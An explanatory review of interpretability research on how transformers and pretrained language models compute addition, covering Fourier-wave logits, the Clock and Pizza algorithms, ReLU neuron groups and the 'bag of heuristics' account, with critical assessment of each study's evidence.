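The best-known evidence for a cosine sum comes from a much smaller network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons to add numbers modulo 113, where 113 counts as 0. They analysed the product of the MLP's output matrix and the unembedding, which they call the neuron-logit map. Each column of this matrix is one neuron's output template over the 113 candidates.

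Ten waves, a cosine and a sine at each of five frequencies, described nearly the whole matrix. The remainder was less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. The periods were about 2.2, 2.7, 2.8, 3.2 and 8.1. Nanda and colleagues also measured how strongly the neurons together activate each wave, and found that these strengths closely follow cos(2πs/T) and sin(2πs/T), as the identity above requires. A weighted sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in the logits. Replacing the network's own logits with this formula made the error on unseen sums even smaller. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

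Modular addition doesn't have the problem of size, because 113 is prime, so no wrong candidate ties with the right one on any of these waves. A single wave would therefore be enough in principle, but whatever its frequency, some wrong candidate scores within 0.0016 of the maximum. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the trade-off for this network. When the answer is 13, a slow wave gives 12 and 14 almost the same score as 13, while a faster wave has a sharper peak at 13 but also has peaks elsewhere. These extra peaks fall in different places for different frequencies, so only the correct answer scores high on all of them. With equal weights on the five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong one, 16 away, scores about 2.6.

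Other work on modular arithmetic has found the same form. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) gives explicit formulas for the weights of a network that adds this way. The formulas work only with suitable phases (the positions of the waves' peaks), because the phases determine where the contributions line up. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a transformer that learns modular multiplication turns it into addition of discrete logarithms, then scores the candidates with a sum of cosines. These networks all do only modular arithmetic, so the results show that training can produce a sum of cosines, but not whether a language model uses one for ordinary addition.

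### Waves in the logits of GPT-2 XL

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, looked for such waves in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer language model with about 1.5 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned it (trained it further) on sums whose operands ran from 0 to 260, so that every answer was a single token. For each pair of operands they picked one of five wordings, such as "Put together 15 and 93." They trained the model on 80% of the examples and kept 10% for the final test, where it got 99.74% right.

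Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens to follow the model's best guess from layer to layer. Between layers 20 and 30, the guess was seldom correct but often within 10 of the correct answer. They also calculated the direct effect of each MLP and attention module on the logits. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raised the logits of even numbers, and attention in layer 40 raised those of numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by 5 or 10. Other modules mainly raised the logits of numbers close to 108. Zhou and colleagues use "approximation" for raising the logits of numbers near the answer, and "classification" for raising the logits of all numbers that share a remainder with it.

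The Fourier transform used to measure these patterns rewrites the logits of the numbers from 0 to 520 as a sum of waves, where the k-th wave has a period of 520/k. Any list of logits can be written this way, but in these lists only a few of the short waves were large. Across the last 15 layers and all the test sums, those waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Unlike the attention modules, the MLPs also produced strong long waves. For 15 + 93, the sum of the five largest waves in the final logits peaked at 108.

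Zhou and colleagues also tested waves individually. When they let the modules write only the wave with a period of 2, the model's answer had the correct parity 99.59% of the time. With only the wave of period 520, the answer was exactly right less than 4% of the time, but the wrong answers clustered around the correct one. This fits the account above, in which short waves correct the imprecision of a long one.

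The main causal evidence comes from filtering, which replaces each module's output with the closest vector whose product with the unembedding contains none of the unwanted waves. The cutoff between long and short waves is a period of 10.4. The table gives the model's accuracy after each type of filtering.

| Waves removed | From attention only | From MLPs only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long periods | 99.12% | 35.89% | 5.94% |
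| Short periods | 78.36% | 98.10% | 27.08% |

As expected, the model kept the right last digit but was off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100 without long waves in the MLPs, and was off by less than 6 without short waves in attention. Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLPs mainly approximate the size of the answer, while attention mainly does the modular addition that determines the last digit.

There is strong evidence for two complementary kinds of wave, but weaker evidence that they are divided between the MLPs and attention. Removing short waves from the MLPs alone lowers accuracy only slightly, but removing them after attention has already lost its own lowers accuracy from 78% to 27%. The MLPs therefore also carry information about the last digit, which the model depends on when attention no longer supplies it. This is the same redundancy as in the invented example. In the conference version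 of the paper, Zhou and colleagues infer from the same table that attention's long waves also contribute to approximation.

Filtering also can't show whether a module computes the last digit or passes it on. Attention brings the operands to the last position, and the embeddings of numbers in GPT-2 XL contain waves with the same short periods. Filtering every attention module could therefore remove the operands' last digits before any MLP receives them, which would produce small errors even if the MLPs did all the adding. The experiments also measure only the sum of the templates of each MLP's neurons, and many different sets of neurons could have the same sum.

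### Models without pretraining

Zhou and colleagues also trained GPT-2 XL on the same sums from random initial weights. It reached 94.44% accuracy, and neither its embeddings nor its logits contained the prominent short waves. All its test answers were within 2 of the correct one, as you would expect if it estimated the size of the sum well but had no separate mechanism for the last digit.

In another experiment they trained GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, from random weights, and it got only 53.95% of the test sums right. When they gave it pretrained number embeddings and kept those fixed, it reached 100% with each of five random seeds. They attribute the improvement to the waves in the embeddings. This is plausible, but they replaced the whole embedding table, which also contains information about the size of numbers, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the waves.

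*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, returned to this question. They trained transformers of about 300 million parameters from scratch on sums up to 999, with each number as a single token. The results depended on the random seed and on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. With one optimiser, the embeddings developed waves, but at periods unrelated to the usual 2, 5 and 10. With the other, one run learned to solve new sums and one never did. So models trained from scratch can develop waves, although the earlier one did not. None of these runs developed the usual periods, which supports a narrower version of the earlier claim.

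Fu and colleagues also warn against inferring too much from a Fourier transform. They trained an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same text as a transformer. The wave with a period of 10 was stronger in the LSTM's number embeddings than in the transformer's, yet a linear probe could not recover the last digit from the LSTM's embeddings. They cite the 2024 paper as one that drew conclusions from Fourier transforms. The criticism applies more to that paper's analysis of embeddings than to its filtering experiments, which changed the model's answers.

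### Later evidence from larger models

MLPs contribute much more to the answer in GPT-J than they appear to in GPT-2 XL. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* found that MLPs account for most of the direct effect on the answer's logit. Of the 20 most important attention heads, only five mainly write the sum to the logits, and these take their input from earlier MLPs. These heads appear to pass on a result that MLPs have already computed, and attention in GPT-2 XL might do the same. But GPT-J was not fine-tuned on addition, so the two models may work differently. The agreement among neurons involves a small part of GPT-J. With 1% of its neurons intact and the rest set to their averages, the model still completed 80% of the prompts.

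*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest real counterpart to the three-neuron example. In layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers identified 28 neurons whose output vectors lie largely in the part of the residual stream that carries the sum. Setting these 28 neurons to zero lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that layer to zero lowered it only to 86%.

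The 28 neurons fall into separate groups, each writing waves of one period: 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Feucht and colleagues drew the output vectors of several groups as arrows for the prompt "four hours after 18:00". Within each group, the arrows, scaled by the neurons' activations, added up to an arrow pointing to the position of 22 on a circle of that group's period. The neurons' outputs combine in the residual stream, a step before the formula's templates. Layer 18 is in the middle of the network, so later layers still have to turn these waves into logits.

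Two of the neurons respond to parity, one when an even and an odd number give an odd sum, and the other when two even numbers give an even sum. Their output vectors are almost identical in the part of the stream that carries the answer, but the neuron for even sums always has a negative activation, so their contributions there point in nearly opposite directions. When Feucht and colleagues ablated only these two neurons, probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbours, much as it moves to the even candidates when the invented parity neuron is missing.

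They also observed a tie like the one between 13 and 113. Llama-3.1-8B uses the same neurons to work out which month is six months after August, by first computing 6 + 8 = 14. When they copied the internal representation of that sum into an ordinary addition prompt, the model raised the scores of both 14 and 114, and sometimes scored 114 higher. They suggest that the model does not represent the hundreds digit there because questions about months never require it. The 28 neurons may also represent long periods incompletely, since most of the drop from 95% to 86% came from sums with two large operands.

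## How a neuron comes to respond to a sum

To help with 7 + 6, a neuron has to respond to a combination of two numbers that reach it separately. Attention copies information about each operand to the "=" position, where both copies add to the residual stream. As long as the attention weights do not depend on the operands, the number that enters the neuron's activation function has the form

f(a) + g(b)

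where f depends only on the first operand and g only on the second. Up to this point, the effect of the 7 is the same whether the other operand is 6 or 60. Something else has to make the two numbers interact, and in an MLP that is the activation function.

### What a linear layer cannot do

Suppose a neuron had no activation function and we wanted it to be most active when the sum is 13. It would have to be more active on 7 + 6 and 6 + 7 than on 6 + 6 and 7 + 7. But

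[f(7) + g(6)] + [f(6) + g(7)] = [f(6) + g(6)] + [f(7) + g(7)]

so its average activation on the two sums that equal 13 is the same as its average on 12 and 14. Such a neuron can rise or fall steadily with a + b, but it can't have a peak at one particular sum.

A layer of only linear neurons could still do ordinary addition in principle. The previous section combined a straight-line template with a fixed curve. That template needs only an activation proportional to a + b, which a linear neuron can supply. But the answer will be wrong if this estimate of the sum is off by more than 0.5.

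A model without activation functions can't solve every case of modular addition, the task in most of the toy studies. In such a model, the logit of a candidate y is F_y(a) + G_y(b), and the correct answer's lead over the next number up sums to zero over all pairs of operands. For a fixed a, the correct answer and the next number up each take every possible value exactly once as b varies, so the F terms cancel in the sum. The G terms cancel for the same reason when b is fixed and a varies. If the correct answer were ahead on every pair, the sum would be positive.

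Activation functions remove this restriction. With s = a + b, three ReLU neurons that each receive a straight line can form a detector for 13:

ReLU(s − 12) − 2 ReLU(s − 13) + ReLU(s − 14)

This equals 1 when the sum is 13 and 0 when it is any other whole number. A network could do ordinary addition this way, with roughly one neuron for each possible sum. The toy networks that researchers have analyzed mostly use waves instead.

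### Two identities for waves

The previous section showed that fixed templates can place a peak at the sum if the neurons together supply cos(ωs) and sin(ωs), where ω = 2π/T and T is the period of the wave. Two identities describe how to get there from separate waves in a and b:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

cos α + cos β = 2 cos((α + β)/2) cos((α − β)/2)

With α = ωa and β = ωb, the first identity gives the quantity needed, but it requires multiplying a wave in a by a wave in b, and a neuron's input only adds them. Attention can multiply them because it scales a vector by a weight, and both the vector and the weight can depend on the operands. If attention doesn't produce the products, the activation function has to.

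The second identity shows that simple addition already produces a factor that depends on the sum. But this factor uses half the angle, so for T = 10 it repeats every 20 numbers and has opposite values at 3 and 13, even though they have the same last digit. It is also multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference a − b, which is irrelevant to the answer.

ReLU repairs the first defect. Applied to a cosine, it gives a sum of several waves:

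ReLU(cos t) = 1/π + ½ cos t + (2/(3π)) cos 2t − …

When t = ωs/2, the cos 2t term is a multiple of cos(ωs), which has the right period. The other terms and the dependence on a − b must cancel across neurons.

### From one neuron to a group

Consider a neuron with the activation

m(a, b) = ReLU(cos(ω(a − p)) + cos(ω(b − q)))

and the template cos(ω(y − p − q)). It fires most strongly when a is at p and b is at q, give or take whole periods, and it raises the numbers around p + q most. (Many papers write the positions of the peaks as phase shifts, with cos(ωa + s₁) in place of cos(ω(a − p)).)

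Parity is the simplest case. With a period of 2, each cosine is 1 or −1, and four neurons cover all the possibilities.

| p | q | Fires when | Raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | a is even and b is odd | odd numbers |
| 1 | 0 | a is odd and b is even | odd numbers |
| 0 | 0 | both are even | even numbers |
| 1 | 1 | both are odd | even numbers |

On 7 + 6, only the neuron in the second row fires. Its activation is 2, so it adds 2 to the odd candidates and subtracts 2 from the even ones. Without ReLU, the neuron in the first row would have an activation of −2. The two neurons have the same template, so they would cancel, and the group would contribute nothing.

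Neurons with longer periods are less tidy. The next table shows one with a period of 10 and peaks at p = 7 and q = 6.

| Prompt | Sum | Input to ReLU | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 6 | 13 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 7 + 7 | 14 | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| 8 + 5 | 13 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| 5 + 8 | 13 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 2 + 11 | 13 | −2.00 | 0 |

This neuron's template peaks at 13, but the neuron is inactive on 2 + 11 and more active on 7 + 7 than on 8 + 5. On a grid of a against b, its activity forms round patches that repeat every ten numbers in both directions, whereas a neuron that detected the sum would produce diagonal stripes. Only a group of neurons with round patches like these, peaking in different places, responds to the sum itself.

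Suppose first that p = q in every neuron and that these positions are evenly spaced over one period. The template turns as p moves, and only the cos 2t part of the ReLU expansion turns at the same rate, so the other parts cancel. The group's total contribution to the logit of y is then proportional to

|cos(ω(a − b)/2)| × cos(ω(y − s))

The second factor peaks at the correct sum. Eight neurons are enough for a good approximation. On the prompt 7 + 6, eight neurons with a period of 10 add 1.63 to candidates ending in 3, 1.37 to those ending in 2, and 1.27 to those ending in 4.

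The first factor still depends on a − b, and it can reduce the group's output to zero. For 7 + 2, the operands are half a period apart, so their waves cancel, all eight inputs are zero, and the group adds nothing to any candidate.

A neuron whose two peaks are also half a period apart, such as p = 7 and q = 2, is fully active on 7 + 2. Including neurons with different offsets between p and q therefore strengthens the group's signal on operand pairs where the other neurons respond weakly or not at all. The following figures compare the group's signal on the operand pairs where it is weakest and strongest, given a full set of neurons for each offset.

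| Offsets between p and q | Weakest signal as a share of the strongest |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0 and half a period | 71% |
| 0, a quarter, a half and three quarters | 92% |

If p and q vary independently over the whole period, the dependence on a − b disappears, and the group contributes a pure cos(ω(y − s)). This works without learned values. A network of 512 such neurons, with periods and peaks drawn at random, can add correctly modulo 113.

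### How a trained network gets there

Nanda and colleagues looked at individual neurons in the network whose logits followed a sum of five cosines. They had trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 and tested it on the rest. For 433 of its 512 neurons, a formula with a single period, made of sines and cosines of a and b and products of two of them, explained more than 85% of the variation in activation. The neurons' templates had the same periods as their formulas. For example, the 44 neurons with a period of about 8.1 had templates with that period and almost nothing else.

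Replacing the 433 activations with these formulas raised the network's loss (its error measure) by only 3% and did not change its accuracy. Keeping only the parts of the formulas that depend on a + b lowered the loss by 77%. So the parts that depend on a − b or on one operand alone appear to be a by-product of how the neurons work.

Nanda and colleagues describe the computation with the first identity, which needs products. They traced some of the multiplication to attention. In each of the four heads, the weight on the first operand was close to 0.5 plus a wave in a minus the same wave in b. In two heads, this weight multiplied information that was mainly a wave of the same period, so the head's output contained products of waves. In the other two heads, the variations in the weights cancelled each other, and together the heads only made the existing waves larger. Attention therefore seems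 to supply products for only two of the five periods, so the ReLU neurons would have to supply the rest.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) objects that the original analysis never explained how the MLP produces the required form. It treats the MLP as doing numerical integration, that is, approximating the area under a curve by adding up a finite number of samples. Each neuron in the group with evenly spaced peaks can be seen as one sample.

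The network developed this method during training. In about the first 1,400 passes through the training data, it learned to answer the training pairs but could not add unseen ones. Accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 passes. Researchers call such a late jump grokking.

To find out what happened in between, Nanda and colleagues repeatedly removed the five periods from the logits and measured the loss on the training pairs. In the first phase, this made little difference. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, it raised the loss more and more, although the loss on unseen pairs hardly changed. The network was already starting to use the waves for sums that it could answer without them. From then until about pass 14,000, what remained of the memorised solution faded and the loss on unseen pairs dropped sharply. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay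 to noise that the memorised solution adds to the general solution's answers.

Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step, seems to cause the change, because the network can solve the task with smaller weights by using waves. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the late jump did not occur. With enough training data, the loss on training and unseen pairs fell together instead of one falling later. Four more networks with other random starting weights also learned to use waves, but each used its own set of three or four periods.

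### The Clock and the Pizza

A network can compute a sum with attention that multiplies or with neurons that add waves. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Clock and the Pizza* that trained networks use both methods. In each case, the embeddings place the numbers around a circle. The Clock algorithm adds the angles of the two operands, just as adding three hours to ten o'clock gives one o'clock. It does this using the first identity, which requires multiplication.

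The Pizza algorithm takes the point midway between the two operands on the circle. All pairs with the same modular sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only needs to determine which line the midpoint is on. Near the rim, the lines divide the disc into slices. This is the second identity, with an absolute value in place of multiplication, and two ReLU neurons are enough for an absolute value. For candidate y, the two algorithms give

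Clock: cos(ω(y − s))

Pizza: |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| × cos(ω(y − s))

The group of neurons with p = q produces the Pizza formula. If the operands are opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. This is why 7 + 2 failed with a period of 10.

Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59, using 80% of the 3,481 pairs. They compared a network with ordinary attention to one whose attention weights were fixed and equal, so attention could not multiply.

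| Measurement | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the logits' response to changes in either operand's embedding (1 = identical) | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Variation in the correct logit among pairs with the same a − b, relative to all pairs | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles of the embeddings | 91.4% | 100% |

For the network with fixed attention, the first row fits the Pizza algorithm, because adding the embeddings treats both operands the same way. The low value in the second row means that a − b largely determines how strongly the network favours the correct answer, as expected from the extra factor. When circles were considered one at a time, the Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance in this network's logits, and the Clock formula about 75%.

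On a single circle, the network with fixed attention got only 32.8% of the sums right, and its accuracy dropped to zero for certain values of a − b. Several circles compensate for one another because operands that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on the next. The network also learned three extra circles that bring opposite operands close together, but these mattered little by the end of training, when removing all three lowered accuracy only to 99.7%.

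Zhong and colleagues also analyzed a simpler trained Pizza network without attention. For one of its circles, 44 hidden units had substantial weights. Their weighted sum closely followed 8 cos(2t + 2) as the input moved round the circle by an angle t. The ReLU expansion predicts this doubling of the angle for a group of neurons.

When the researchers gradually varied the strength of attention, networks switched from Pizza to Clock at a fairly sharp boundary, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. But these comparisons cover only a minority of their networks. Among the one-layer transformers, 34% had embeddings that met the paper's strict test for circles, and the share was at most 12% for those with two to four layers. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers don't explain.

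### Are they really two algorithms?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the Clock occurs in practice. They downloaded the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, grouped each network's neurons by period, and examined the inputs to the activation functions of one group in each. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation. The operand pairs filled a disc, as the Pizza algorithm predicts, rather than lying on a circle, as the Clock predicts.

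Their explanation depends on the positions of the peaks. The inputs form a disc if p = q in every neuron, and a torus (the surface of a ring), which takes four dimensions, if p and q are independent. The torus appeared in a network that receives the two embeddings side by side instead of added together, and so can weight each operand separately. The activations of its groups hardly depended on a − b, consistent with the cancellation worked out above.

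Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues infer from the disc in the Clock network that the network's logits also depend on a − b. Zhong and colleagues measured the logits directly and found that a − b explains far less in the Clock network than in the Pizza network. The newer result, from Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, is good evidence that the MLP's neurons receive much the same input in both networks. But the outputs still differ, so the two networks may combine their neurons differently.

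In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) propose a common description that allows for such differences. They trained MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, and found that most first-layer neurons are what they call simple neurons, which have the form used in this section: a cosine in each operand with the same period, and a template that peaks at the sum of the two peaks. Replacing first-layer neurons with fitted simple ones usually left accuracy unchanged. In deeper transformers, many neurons in later layers also contained waves in a + b itself, so the simple form did not describe them.

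The proposed algorithm is an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Under the exact theorem, a number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 must be 10. This relies on 91 being 7 times 13, and a prime modulus such as 59 has no such smaller factors. Instead, each group of neurons with the same period gives more weight to all the numbers near the peaks of a wave with that period, and only the correct answer is near a peak for every period.

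McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of periods needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, six periods chosen at random have at least a 90% chance of giving the correct answer a lead of more than 10% of its score. For a modulus of 1,000, seven are enough. The number of periods in trained networks with learned embeddings grew in the same way.

The word "universal" in their title needs care because they define the favoured sets of numbers so broadly that any neuron that follows a wave qualifies, as they note in their proof. The substantial finding is that first-layer neurons follow such waves in many different networks, though the networks can still differ in how they turn these waves into logits.

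### What changes in ordinary addition

Waves suit modular addition because both return to their starting point after a fixed distance. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* contrasts this with a slide rule, where numbers lie along a line and adding means moving along it. Modulo 113, 100 + 20 is 7, and moving 20 places on from 100 around a circle with 113 positions gives that answer without an extra step. In ordinary addition the answer is 120, so a model also needs the straight line or long wave described in the previous section.

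Two-digit subtraction has no wrap-around, and a one-layer transformer can learn it with a mixture of straight-line and wave terms. In one such network, when a was at least as large as b, the input to each MLP neuron was close to a straight line in a − b plus a wave in each operand. When a was smaller, attention swapped the operands, and the MLP reused the same calculation. Some neurons had templates that shifted the scores smoothly from small to large numbers, while others had templates with short waves. How the ReLU step combines the waves in this network is only partly clear, because formulas fitted to the activations reproduced its answers well only when the product terms were enlarged, for reasons that remain unexplained.

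Ordinary addition also spreads operand pairs less evenly across answers than modular addition does. Modulo 113, every answer has 113 pairs of operands. In ordinary addition with operands from 0 to 99, the sum 99 has 100 pairs, while 0 and 198 have one each. A method that treats all positions on the circle alike fits modular addition better than ordinary addition.

The training differs even more. The modular networks trained only on sums. Their training data covered a large share of all possible pairs, and they went through it tens of thousands of times under strong weight decay. A pretrained language model trains on ordinary text, where some sums appear often and many hardly ever, and where the same number tokens also appear in dates, prices and page numbers. Nanda and colleagues note that their progress measures are specific to small networks on one task, so the three phases of training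 may not occur in a language model.

The periods also differ. In the modular networks they varied with the random starting weights, whereas the short waves in GPT-2 XL fit decimal notation. The identities hold for any period, so the same kind of neuron could work in both. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* argues that GPT-J does use a form of the Clock algorithm.

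## Addition as a collection of heuristics

Most neurons in the toy networks of the previous section follow waves. Nikankin and colleagues examined single neurons in pretrained language models and described them in everyday arithmetical terms. For example, one neuron is active when the first operand is small, and another when the answer lies in a certain range. They call such rules heuristics and argue that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each favour some answers over others.

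A heuristic neuron, in the full sense, fires according to a simple numerical property and has an output template that raises the scores of numbers with that property. For example, neuron 12439 in layer 24 of Llama-3-8B is most active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68 = 158, and its template raises the scores of numbers in that range. Singling out 158 also requires the templates of other active neurons.

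### Types of heuristic

Nikankin and colleagues plotted neurons' firing patterns, looked for recognisable shapes, and settled on five types. Four apply to addition, and the table gives an example neuron from Llama-3-8B for each. The fifth occurs only in division, where a neuron can fire mainly for two to four unrelated results, such as 4, 5 and 7.

| Type | Condition | Example | Numbers its template raises most |
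|---|---|---|---|
| Range | An operand or the result lies in an interval | Layer 31, neuron 9208 (addition) | 254, 255, 253, 256, 250 |
| Remainder | An operand or the result leaves a given remainder | Layer 29, neuron 1647 (subtraction) | 192, 384, 288, 576, 336 |
| Digit pattern | An operand or the result has certain digits in certain places | Layer 31, neuron 2919 (addition) | 164, 163, 464, 363, 63 |
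| Identical operands | The operands are equal | Layer 30, neuron 8806 (subtraction) | 0, 000, 006, 002, 004 |

The labels are approximate. The ten numbers that neuron 9208 raises most are exactly 250 to 259, but its labels are "result from 240 to 270", "result from 250 to 300" and "tens digit 5". Label ranges come in a few fixed lengths. Neuron 1647 has the label "result divisible by 8", although its top ten numbers are all divisible by 16.

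Some neurons respond only to the operands, and their templates, unlike those of direct heuristics, do not raise the answer. Neuron 10226 in layer 16 is active when the operands are small, yet the numbers it raises most include 922, 322 and 873. Neuron 1463 in layer 17 responds to operands that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. The sum of two such operands always ends in 4 or 9, but nine of the ten numbers the neuron raises most end in 2, so its template seems to repeat a property of the operands. Nikankin and colleagues include neurons like these in the proposed bag as indirect heuristics and suggest that later layers use their output.

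Simple features of single numbers are available even earlier. The first MLP works on each operand before attention copies it to the "=" position. In that MLP, neuron 8969 is active for numbers that end in 8, neuron 7101 for numbers above 100, and neuron 6206 for numbers near 17 or 170. Later neurons could combine features like these into more complicated conditions.

### How the neurons were found and labelled

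The study covers Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The two Llama models solve 97% of additions with operands from 0 to 300. Without worked examples in the prompt, Pythia-6.9B solves 30% and GPT-J 23%. Nikankin and colleagues analysed prompts that the models complete correctly, so their results for Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J describe a minority of sums.

They first used activation patching on 100 prompts per operation to find the circuit, the part of the model that does the task. For addition in Llama-3-8B, six attention heads and all the MLPs reached a faithfulness of 0.97. Multiplication needed 20 heads and reached only 0.90. Three of the heads, one for each operand and one for the operator, serve all four operations.

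They then patched individual neurons from layer 16 onwards. The 200 neurons with the largest effects in each layer were enough for high faithfulness. The MLPs in earlier layers stayed intact in that test, so these 3,200 neurons are not enough to add numbers alone. The sets for different operations overlap only partly. For an average pair of operations, the shared neurons make up 54% of the neurons that are in at least one of the two sets.

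To label a neuron, they compared its strongest prompts with the prompts that satisfy a heuristic's condition. If k prompts satisfy the condition, the score is

score = (number of the neuron's k strongest prompts that satisfy the condition) / k

A neuron receives the label if its score is at least 0.6. For conditions on the operands, "strongest" means the highest activation. For conditions on the result, Nikankin and colleagues first multiply the activation by the template's entry for the correct answer, so the ranking reflects how much the neuron contributes to each correct answer. This method gave at least one label to 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation.

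That figure is less impressive for broad conditions. Half of all prompts have an even first operand, so a neuron unrelated to parity would score about 0.5, not far below the threshold. The chance score is about a third for "first operand up to 100" and a tenth for a particular last digit. Nikankin and colleagues chose the threshold by estimating false matches by hand, and they tested every neuron against a long list of conditions.

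Multiplying a neuron's activation by its template can also produce a label that reflects mainly the template. If a neuron is equally active on every sum and its template raises 150 to 180, the product is largest on sums with results in that range. The method would then label it a result-range heuristic, even though its activation has nothing to do with the result. The patching step would exclude this neuron, because swapping a constant activation changes nothing, but it would not exclude one that follows some other property and gets its label mainly from its template.

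### Removing heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues ran two ablation experiments to test whether the model uses the heuristics its neurons are labeled with. In the first, they set all the neurons with a given label to zero, then tested 100 prompts that satisfy the heuristic's condition and 100 that do not. Accuracy on the matching prompts fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. For most heuristics, it fell less on the other prompts.

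The model still solved about two thirds of the matching prompts after losing a whole type of heuristic. Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons. Neurons with the label often fail to fire on some of the matching prompts, and heuristics of other types also support the answer to each prompt. The second reason fits template interference, where the correct answer can keep its lead when one group of contributions disappears, but a different backup mechanism could produce the same result.

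The second experiment targeted several heuristics at once. The operands and correct answer of each prompt determined which heuristics applied. Ablating the neurons that scored highest for those heuristics reduced accuracy much more than ablating the same number of neurons from heuristics that did not apply. This difference appeared in all four models and was larger in Llama-3-70B than in Pythia-6.9B or GPT-J.

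This is good evidence that the labels help to predict which neurons matter for a prompt. However, the targeted neurons were those with the highest scores, while the control neurons were random, so part of the difference could come from removing neurons with cleaner or stronger patterns. A control that removed the highest-scoring neurons for heuristics that don't apply to the prompt would separate the two explanations.

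The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that the unordered combination of heuristic types explains most of the model's accuracy. Nikankin and colleagues' ablations show that the labelled neurons are necessary, and the faithfulness test shows that their real activations are nearly sufficient in the later layers, but neither experiment shows that the labels capture everything important about those activations. A direct test would be to replace each neuron's activation with the value its labels predict and check whether the model still adds correctly. Nanda and colleagues did something similar in their toy network when they replaced activations with fitted formulas.

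"Unordered" also describes some of the neurons better than others. Direct heuristics all add to the same logits, so their order doesn't affect the total. Indirect heuristics only help if a later layer uses their output, so the order of the layers matters for them.

### Errors and training

Llama-3-8B gets some problems wrong. A bag of heuristics could fail because it lacks rules for certain prompts, or because its rules give the correct answer too little support. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that the model answers correctly with 50 that it gets wrong. The wrong ones had more associated heuristic neurons on average, so missing rules do not seem to be the cause. The heuristic neurons' total contribution to the correct answer's logit was slightly higher on the prompts that the model got right.

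The second result only weakly supports the other explanation. A model answers wrongly when another number has a higher logit than the correct one, but this comparison leaves out the other numbers. A heuristic that fires by mistake and raises the logit of 168 could cause an error even if the contribution to the logit of 158 is normal.

The researchers also examined Pythia-6.9B during training, using checkpoints every 10,000 steps from step 23,000, the first at which it did arithmetic well enough to study, to the final step, 143,000. The final model's heuristic neurons acquired their roles gradually. At each earlier checkpoint, they already accounted for an average of 79% of the total contribution of that checkpoint's heuristic neurons. Ablating 25 neurons per layer, chosen to match the prompt, brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint.

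Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the heuristics are the main mechanism from early in training and do not replace an older one. Their evidence counts against a sudden change of method after step 23,000, like the grokking seen in toy networks. But it can't rule out a broader mechanism that relies on the same neurons, because removing those neurons would break that mechanism too. *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (Deng et al., 2026) reaches a related conclusion about multiplication. It argues that models first learn easy shortcuts that depend on few tokens and later add more complex patterns, without ever learning the algorithm.

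### The same neurons for symbols, words and code

All these experiments used bare expressions such as "226 − 68 =". A model might use quite different neurons for the same calculation in a story or a line of Python. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (July 2026) compares the three formats in Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B. For each format and operation, it ranks the neurons by patching, using 100 prompts that the model answers correctly, and then looks for those that rank highly in all three formats.

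The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and declined further down the ranking. When the researchers kept only shared neurons from layer 16 onwards and replaced the rest with averages, roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer were enough to bring faithfulness on addition close to that of the full model. Removing the shared neurons quickly lowered faithfulness, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. The researchers left attention and the earlier layers intact in these tests.

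They also looked for operand pairs that the model gets right in one format and wrong in another. For addition and subtraction, copying the activations of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the errors on bare expressions. For multiplication, this corrected 80 to 85%. Copying the activations of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

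The researchers infer that the formats share a circuit and that failures come from different activation states within it. The evidence for a shared circuit is strong. But the activations copied from a successful run may already contain the correct answer, in which case copying them would correct the output whatever had caused the failure. The fault may well occur earlier in the computation, for example in how attention delivers the operands. This is more plausible because Mamidanna and colleagues found that their stripped-down route for the operands worked on bare sums but failed on word problems.

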